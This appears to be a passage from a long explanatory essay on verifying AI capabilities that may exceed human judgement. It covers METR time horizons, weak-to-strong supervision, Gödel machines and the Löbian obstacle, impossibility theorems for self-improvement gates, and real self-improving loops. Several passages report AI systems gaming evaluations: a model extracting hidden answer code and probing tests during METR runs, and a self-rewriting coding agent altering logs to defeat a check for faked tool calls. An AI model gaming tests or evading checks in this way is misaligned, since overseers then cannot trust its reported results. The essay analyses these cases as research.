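METR avoids part of this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it, so the difficulty can be known before any AI system has completed the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

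METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the final step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

Pr(success on a task of length *t*) = σ(*k*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

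Here *h* is the horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.6, the system succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. This is Rasch's formula with *k* added as a slope, where log *h* is the ability and log *t* is the difficulty.

Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.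 Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR also calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people that long or longer. Long tasks are hard to include because one attempt at a 16-hour task takes a professional two working days, and a failed attempt doesn't give METR a completion time. If a system could solve half of all such tasks, its success rate on a random five would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

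When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it hid code in its interim submissions to find out about the tests it would face. The result depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
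|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but no one can tell from a trend alone whether a system has departed from it.

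Another suite, which measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, has had similar trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra solved nearly all of it, so the researchers could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

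This is the clearest sign so far that progress on checkable tasks does not carry over fully to other tasks. We can trust the staff's low marks only as long as the staff are better judges than the models. METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so it can't include a task that no person could ever complete.

### Wrong about the level, right about the order?

An extrapolation can be badly wrong about how good a system is and still rank two systems correctly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, so others have used those scores to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google reported about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41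 times Google's.

Some of this gap arises because METR's human times are for people who are new to a project. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. He argues well against using the extrapolated horizons to forecast what AI systems can do at work. But OpenAI's own estimate of its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours also rose, from 23% in March to 46% in October. The benchmarks seem to have overstated how capable AI systems were, and perhaps how fast they were improving, but to have been right that they were improving.

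Errors in the human times have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking account of failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor does not change the ranking of the systems. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but the analysis could not test whether it did.

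### Rehearsing with a hidden answer key

Researchers can test an extrapolation by pretending that they can't mark some of the answers they can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a version that became known as *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result.

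Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022. Their participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long stories they had too little time to read. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts. People with the model did substantially better than either people or the model alone, so they must have been able to tell some of its good answers from its bad ones.

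*Weak-to-strong* experiments replace the non-experts with a small model. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced them in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on the answers that the small one gives, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how good it could have been.

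The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its answers is right 72% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A negative PGR means that the large model did worse than its supervisor.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, and the teacher's labels mostly show it which task to do. Suppose the teacher is a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes random mistakes. The student will learn the difference between praise and criticism more easily than it will learn the mistakes. But if the teacher labels every review containing "not" as negative, the student may learn that rule instead.

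In 2023 the results depended heavily on the task. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, an extra training term that favoured GPT-4's own predictions brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. The term raised the typical PGR from about 25% to almost 80% where the gap between teacher and student was widest. When the task was predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the PGR was only about 10%.

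Later experiments show that the method can fail when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on data that differed from what the weak supervisor had learned from. The student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption. An examiner who moves from questions we can mark to questions we can't faces a similar shift, and probably a larger one.

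All such rehearsals have a hidden answer key, which is a reason to doubt that their results carry over to questions nobody can mark. Calculating any of the three terms in the PGR formula requires the key, so nobody could calculate PGR for those questions. Researchers may also use the key to choose between methods or decide when to stop training. The strong model has usually been trained on a lot of human writing about the task, so weak labels may only be drawing out what it already learned from people. That could not happen with answers no person has known.

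The usual reply is that a trend across widening gaps is still evidence. If a method recovers 80%, 78% and then 77% of the gap as the student gets further ahead of its supervisor, its performance will probably not drop sharply at the next step, whereas a fall from 80% to 60% to 20% is a warning that it may fail. Engineers reason the same way about a bridge design that they can test only at smaller scales.

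I would accept this reply if the trends agreed, but so far they don't. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reported larger improvements when the two models were close in size, which suggests that supervision gets worse as the gap widens. But in Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction experiments, the scores exposed deceptive models better as the gap grew, though this was shown mostly with models that had been told to deceive.

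Researchers could remove part of the objection by fixing the method, the stopping point and a predicted score before anyone sees the answer key. They could also train the strong model on text with everything about the subject removed, which would be expensive but would show whether the model was relying on human answers. Neither measure helps with the last step, from questions people can answer to ones they can't.

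## Does it help in principle to let the system modify itself?

A system that can answer questions beyond human grasp might also be able to judge which of two systems answers them better. It could then replace the examiner, test changes to its own code and keep the ones that make it more intelligent.

This hope goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so by the same reasoning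 the machine should be better than people at telling whether a successor is an improvement.

Suppose a system rewrites part of its code and reports that the new version solves more problems. If the problems are beyond human grasp, people can't check whether the report is true and would have to trust it. Every doubt about the system's answers applies to its report as well. Good's proviso has the same weakness, since a machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the advice is honest and correct.

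Self-modification does offer one possible advantage. People would only ever have to examine the first system if two things were true:

- The first system reliably judges whether a successor is an improvement.
- Any system that judges reliably approves only successors that also judge reliably.

People could test the first claim while the system is still weak enough for them to check its answers. The second claim would then extend the guarantee to every later version, however far it surpassed them. But the second claim must hold almost without exception. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving reliability, the chance that reliability survives 100 handovers is only about 37%. Once it is lost, the system may keep approving changes that reinforce its errors. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, lists "self-confirming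 loops" among the characteristic failures of such systems. Some researchers have therefore looked for a way to *prove* that a change is good before the system makes it.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that does this. Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, an online lecture, presents the design as a formal version of Good's idea. It works as follows:

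1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its *utility function*, a formula for how well it is doing that includes the cost of computation.
2. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code, together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
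3. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the rewrite. This may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

For example, suppose the machine earns one point per task, each task takes ten steps, and a million steps remain. The present code will earn 100,000 points. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to make and cuts each task to 7.5 steps would earn 133,200. If the rewrite also leaves the proof searcher intact, the machine can still look for further improvements, so it loses little by switching now instead of waiting for a better rewrite.

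In the step 2 comparison, leaving the code alone includes everything the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for another one. The utility function also covers the machine's whole future, so a rewrite that would lead to harmful rewrites later should fail. For the same reason, the machine can't switch to a utility function that is easier to satisfy unless the switch scores well under the present one.

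In return, the machine gives up every useful rewrite that it cannot prove is useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a program can list the axioms. Some of those statements may be about useful rewrites. Other rewrites have proofs that are too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That seems hasty, because people often adopt improvements, such as a new chess engine, on evidence alone. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" also relied on evidence. It undid any changes to a learning program that were not followed by faster gains in reward.

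Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the system's axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for a rewrite to help in the real world. If a robot's axioms include the false claim that its battery lasts a year, it could prove, without any contradiction, that it should adopt a disastrous plan.

The design is attractive to an examiner because a small program could check the proof, so nobody has to trust the machine. But somebody must first write "more intelligent" as a formula. That is feasible if it means "proves more theorems in Lean per hour", but nobody knows how to do it for "gives better medical advice". Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine either.

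### Why a system cannot vouch for its own reasoning

A more intelligent successor will make decisions that its predecessor can't predict. The predecessor therefore has to approve the successor's way of reasoning as a whole, and this leads to a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their set-up as a chain of agents, each of which must prove that building the next one will achieve a certain goal. The difficulty arises in these steps, with safety as the goal:

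1. The first system acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
2. Its successor will use the same axioms and follow the same rule. The first system doesn't know what the successor will do, but knows that it will have a proof that each of its actions is safe.
3. To approve the successor, the first system must get from "there is a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action may be.
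4. Its axioms must therefore prove "if X is provable from these axioms, then X is true" for every statement X of this kind.
5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, they can prove this only for statements X that they already prove.
6. So if the axioms did support a blanket approval, they would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. In the notation of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), where Σ ⊢ X means that the system Σ proves X, Löb's theorem is:

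if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

Löb's theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose Σ proves "if X is provable, then X". Adding "X is false" as an axiom gives a larger system, which proves that Σ does not prove X. This amounts to the larger system proving its own consistency, because it is inconsistent exactly when Σ proves X. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent, so Σ proves X.

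The obstacle prevents the first system from approving its successor's proofs in advance, but the system could still check each one as it arrives. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses a similar gap. For any particular text, a consistent system can prove that it is not a proof of 0 = 1, but the system can't prove that no such text exists. Checking each proof would be safe, but the successor could then never act on reasoning that its predecessor had no time to check.

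A system can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but Good had in mind successors that improve on their predecessors. Let T₀ be the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉. After ten such handovers, the latest system uses T₀ and can't approve another that uses the same axioms.

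None of this is evidence that the successor is untrustworthy. If both systems use the same axioms, the successor's proofs are as reliable as its predecessor's. Mathematicians similarly trust the axioms of arithmetic without being able to prove the axioms' soundness from the axioms themselves.

### Trusting a mind that one cannot predict

Researchers call a design *tiling* if each agent can approve a successor of the same kind, so that the pattern repeats. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares treat the wider problem of reasoning reliably about a more intelligent successor as part of making self-improving systems safe. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that writers can't say exactly what a character far more intelligent than themselves would do.

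Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that its search was aimed at winning and was effective. An examiner who can't follow a system's answers needs a similar belief about that system. The programmers' belief was easier to justify, because they had written the search themselves and the rules of chess defined exactly what counted as a win.

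The Löbian obstacle is easy to repair badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts it with the *procrastination paradox*, which affects agents that trust their future selves without a reason. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Each later version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Each version's belief that its successor is reliable is false, even though it never leads to a contradiction.

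Other responses change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions common in models of knowledge and belief. The first is that an agent that believes A, and believes that A implies B, also believes B. The second is that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. The third is that an agent believes everything the logic can prove. Together with self-referential sentences, these assumptions imply Löb's theorem, so a logic that avoids the theorem must weaken at least one of them or limit self-reference. The paper presents two such logics and argues that they are still reasonable models of human-like belief. However, an examiner needs the agent's trust to be correct as well as free of contradiction.

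Giving up certainty may be a more natural solution. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Relying on probabilities is closer to how people trust each other, since they usually go by evidence rather than proof. But for questions beyond human grasp, that evidence has to come from imperfect methods such as those in the earlier sections.

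The logician Samuel Allen Alexander found a related limit in 2019 by measuring the intelligence of idealised agents with *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1 and so on. Computer programs can describe many ordinals, but it is often hard to tell whether a given program does. In Alexander's measure, an agent's level is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal the agent can recognise from such a description.

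If agent A knows the program that generates agent B's knowledge, and knows that everything B claims to know is true, then A can list all the ordinals B recognises, add them together in order, and add one. The result is larger than all of them, so A's level must be higher than B's. For example, if B recognises only the counting numbers, its level is ω, and A can reach at least ω + 1. A system therefore can't know for certain both the code and the truthfulness of a successor whose level is as high as its own. And since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, a chain of agents that each know the next one in this way must end.

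Alexander offered this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it seems stronger as evidence against a *certified* one. A system could still build a successor that ranks above it, know the successor's code and have excellent evidence that the successor's claims are true, lacking only certainty. The measure also covers only one skill of ideal agents, recognising ordinals, which is much narrower than the working sense of "more intelligent".

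### Can a program recognise every improvement?

Most systems that modify themselves today make a change, test it and keep it if the result is good enough, without trying to prove anything. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* what such a procedure could guarantee. Their model has a *proposer*, which suggests replacing the current program *p* with a candidate *q*, and a *gate*, a program that always reaches a decision to accept or reject. The *true score* is how good a program really is, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Ideally, the gate would accept every candidate with a higher true score than *p* and reject all the others.

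No gate can do this for all candidates. To see why, take a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposer now writes a candidate *q* that runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

| Gate's decision on *q* | Output of *q* | True score of *q* | Gate's mistake |
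|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, no better than *p* | It accepted a change that is not an improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1, better than *p* | It rejected an improvement |

The candidate is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A theorem by Stephen Kleene from the 1930s guarantees that programs like *q*, which refer to their own code, exist. The argument also works for any other true score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others, so even a perfect understanding of what counts as good would not help.

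Moser and colleagues also consider a seemingly easier task, in which the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly and only has to pick one improvement from the proposer's list whenever there is one. Any gate fails at this for some list, even if it can read the program that generates the list. The list can consist of one candidate that scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of *p*. The gate then either picks that candidate, which makes the candidate no better than *p*, or misses the only improvement.

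Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tossed at most ten coins and made the right decision with a probability of at least two thirds on every candidate, an ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority decision, which would always be right. Since no ordinary program can always be right, no such gate exists. The same reasoning covers any random gate that always stops, however many coins it tosses.

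Keeping the gate secret gives some practical protection, because a proposer with no information about how the gate works can't write *q* except by chance. But *q* still exists, so the gate can't be right about every candidate. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Secrecy would be especially hard to maintain if a self-modifying system can read the code of its own gate.

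The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because software companies have worked under the same kind of limit for decades. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate that judges candidates one by one, their theorem is close to a restatement of one that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no program can reliably decide, from the code of an arbitrary program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So nobody can write a perfect automatic test for updates to a spreadsheet either. The new paper mainly adds the explicit candidate that exploits the gate and the extension to searching a list.

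Limits on time and on the number of proposals make a reliable gate possible. Suppose a candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a million steps, the gate considers at most 100 proposals, and the proposer has a fixed time to produce each one. The gate can then run every candidate for a million steps and pick the first that scores higher than *p*. The trick behind *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the gate, which runs programs for up to a million steps. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the gate can calculate them in advance.

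But with these limits, the gate now reliably recognises improvements in a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in, rather than in the true score. For example, a program that outputs 1 after two million steps has a true score of 1 but a proxy score of 0.

### Three approved updates that make a system worse

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the proxy score rises every time while the true score falls, even though the gate never makes a mistake about the proxy score and no candidate tries to trick it.

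Take six tasks. The true score is the number of tasks that a system eventually solves, and the proxy score is the number that it solves within the time limit. The first system solves all six, but takes too long on each. Every update then speeds up one task and ruins another:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
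| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts all three updates, since each raises the proxy score by 1, but by the end the system can solve only half of what it could at the start. With more tasks, the same pattern can continue for longer, and it always ends with the same loss of half.

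A longer time limit would expose the loss. If an examiner had kept a frozen copy of the original system and gave both versions plenty of time, the original would win by six tasks to three. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally testing with a larger budget. It is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer learned when those tests took place.

The remedy of allowing extra time may not be available for questions beyond human grasp. The table's numbers would stay the same if "slow" were replaced with "correct, but nobody can check it" and "fast" with "correct, with a proof in Lean". The original system would give six correct answers and get no marks, while the final one would give three and get a mark for each. Extra time would no longer reveal the loss, because the examiner still couldn't tell that the original system's answers were right. A system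 could therefore become better at producing answers that people can certify while becoming worse at finding correct ones.

The construction shows only that this can happen. If most changes that improve the proxy score also improve the true score, a system may get better over many updates despite a few bad ones. Whether most changes improve both scores depends on the same kind of link between markable and unmarkable questions that extrapolation requires.

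A proxy score can also mislead if it comes from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that changes its own methods whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. This learner resembles a Gödel machine that looks only one step ahead. In the paper's example, it sorts numbers into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it can make the polynomial more complicated. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any ten examples perfectly, even if their classes were assigned by coin toss. The learner could therefore prove that the more complicated polynomial fits its data better, yet be no better at classifying the next number.

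The paper proves that a self-modifying learner keeps the usual guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of all the models it could ever adopt. Capacity is roughly the largest number of examples that the models can fit however those examples are labeled. The paper suggests accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on how much data there is.

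The margin matters because a system that tries many changes will sometimes be lucky. Suppose it scores 50% on average and tries 1,000 changes that make no difference, testing each on 1,000 questions. The luckiest change will typically appear to add about five percentage points. The capacity limit is harder to apply to modern AI, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can memorise random labels and still often do well on new examples, so a system that exceeds the limit won't necessarily fail. In any case, the validation data need correct labels, which people lack for questions beyond their grasp.

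### Would it help to have people at the gate?

The theorems about gates concern the worst case. They don't rule out a gate that correctly classifies nearly every candidate it receives in practice, and Moser and colleagues say explicitly that self-improvement can still occur. Experiments are needed to find out how often a real proposer produces candidates that exploit its gate.

We can also guarantee half of what an ideal gate would do. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and one that accepts everything never misses a good one. More usefully, a gate can accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. In the example above, proving that *q* is better than *p* includes proving that *p* never outputs 1. Some programs run forever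 but can't be proved to do so, so the gate can't recognise every improvement.

An examiner can conclude that a system has become more intelligent without recognising every improvement it could have made. If ten accepted changes each came with a valid proof, the tenth version is better than the original, even if the gate rejected a hundred other good changes. This is the most promising result for questions beyond human grasp, but it applies only where somebody can define the true score formally and the system can find the proofs.

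The theorems cover only procedures that a computer can carry out in full, so they don't apply to gates that consult people. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But people wouldn't necessarily do better. If Deutsch is right that a computer could reproduce the workings of a brain, then a computer could also reproduce a committee that always votes within a month. In principle, somebody could then write a candidate that behaves well only if the committee rejects it. People can, however, add information from outside the system, such as the result of an experiment or a patient's health a year later.

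People add much less when they can't grasp the answers and no such information is available. Someone choosing between two versions whose answers look equally baffling may pick the one that sounds more convincing, and a proposer can learn to exploit that. Or they may follow an AI system's advice. In that case the adviser makes the gate's decisions, even though a person is part of the gate, and the theorems apply to the adviser.

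We then need to know whether the adviser is reliable, which leads back to Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. One suggested way out is a verifier that checks itself, but he notes that an error in such a verifier could make it wrongly report that it is correct. Adding verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, as with agreement among models. A system that modifies itself inherits most of its code and training from the version that approved it, and so probably many of that version's blind spots. Approval by a long line of predecessors may therefore be little stronger as evidence than approval by one.

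## What happens in practice when a system judges its own improvements?

In most of today's self-improving systems, a language model suggests changes to the system's instructions, code or training. The system keeps a new version if it scores higher than the current one on a fixed set of test questions. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without anyone watching.

The impossibility theorem about gates relies on a specially built candidate that few real proposers would write. The failures researchers have recorded are more ordinary, and the simplest occurs even when the answer key is perfect.

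### Mistaking luck for progress

Suppose the old and new versions of a system each have an independent 50% chance of answering any given question correctly. On a 40-question test, the new version will still score higher about 46% of the time. A process that retests both versions in every round and accepts the new one if it scores higher would therefore accept nearly half of all useless changes.

A gate that stores the current version's score accepts fewer false improvements, because each candidate has to beat a score already raised by luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how such a gate behaves when no candidate is better than the original. If the errors in the scores are independent, the gate accepts about 4 of the first 99 changes. The reported score rises by about 2.5 standard errors, or 20 percentage points on the 40-question test, although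 the system hasn't improved. More questions would reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many.

*PACE*, a paper by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), measured how often real loops make this mistake. It used small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and let a second model edit only their written instructions. The gate tested each edit on 40 school arithmetic questions and accepted it if the score went up. A set of 120 questions that the gate never used then showed whether the accepted edits had really helped.

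In one group of runs, the models generated text with some randomness, as deployed models do, and no large improvement was available. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Size of model | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that brought no real gain | Change in accuracy by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | none |

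The loss in the middle row varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance, and some of the edits that seemed to help may also have done so by luck on the 120 questions. But the gate clearly approved many changes that did nothing useful, and it did much the same on a second arithmetic test and on multiple-choice science questions.

### Betting on a change before accepting it

ZayxShawn's remedy is a gate that bets on each candidate:

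1. The gate starts with a stake of 1.
2. It gives both versions the same question and ignores the result if both are right or both are wrong.
3. If only the candidate is right, the stake grows by half. If only the current version is right, the stake halves.
4. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

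If the candidate is no better than the current version, this is at best a fair game, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops at 20 would make money on average if the stake reached 20 more than one time in 20, which a fair game doesn't allow. So the chance of ever accepting such a candidate is at most 5%, however often the gate checks the results.

In the runs from the table, the betting gate accepted about one edit per three runs for each of the two smaller models and none for the largest. Accuracy stayed about the same. Some models were also given a deliberately planted harmful instruction, so that the proposer could make one large improvement by removing it. The betting gate accepted that change and nothing else. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 74 points on average, with little variation between runs. The simple rule gained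 54 points on average and did badly in some runs because it also accepted harmful edits.

The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a gate that tests 100 useless candidates may still accept about five. Chen and colleagues mention another acceptance rule, REUSE, that controls the error over a whole run. In its developers' experiments, it cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

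A betting gate also misses small gains. If a candidate would win 60% of the questions on which the two versions differ, its losses at these stakes would still outweigh its wins, so the gate would reject it more often than not, even with unlimited questions. In a test with a milder planted handicap worth 18 points, the betting gate recovered 14 of them, while the simple rule recovered all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits.

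A more serious problem for questions beyond human grasp is that each bet needs a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, a candidate that repeats the key's mistake wins the bet. The betting gate protects against luck, but it would accept a candidate that was reliably better at matching a wrong key.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Jenny Zhang and colleagues gave the loop much more freedom in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Their system is a coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites this program while the language model stays the same. Each new version is tested on programming tasks, and despite the system's name, it proves nothing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system keeps an archive of its versions and grows a tree from them. A version that isn't currently the best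 can therefore still have descendants, and one of those may outperform every earlier version.

The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, from which OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Luck is unlikely to explain gains this large. If 80 equally good versions each took a test of 200 tasks and scored 20% on average, the luckiest would typically score only about 27%.

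The researchers also recorded a case in which the system gamed its measure. Language models sometimes write text that looks like the output of a tool they never ran, and the researchers asked the system to reduce this habit. They had every real tool call leave a marker in the log. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a tool call. One version made some genuine progress, but another scored highly by changing the log so that it no longer used the markers. The check then found nothing, although the problem remained. Such gaming was more common when the system could read the check's code, so the researchers hid that code. The hidden check still failed because the system could change the log it depended on.

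The researchers caught this because they could read the changed code and see that the problem was still there. Ordinary software tests would often miss a bad change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on one coding agent in which its existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, while tests from a search designed to catch such revisions rejected 59.9%.

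They also describe an attack on Hyperagents, a later system that can rewrite its own procedure for improvement. Some of its practice tasks used websites with untrusted security certificates, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its descendants inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A gate that tests only whether the code works would not have rejected the change.

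### Training on the most common answer

In all of these loops, somebody knew the right answers or had written the tests. Other researchers have tried to do without either by training a model on its own judgements.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model with seven billion parameters answer each question 32 times. They treated its most common answer as correct. Attempts that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The training made rewarded attempts more likely, then moved on to the next questions.

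The method worked surprisingly well at first. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. With each training set, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, a set of more than 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the performance that training with correct answers eventually achieved.

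A model can learn from its own votes because its most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt. If it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers, the vote picks the right answer, and training makes that answer more common. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training reinforces the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training of this kind drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give. The method therefore improves accuracy on questions where that answer is right and reduces it where that answer is wrong.

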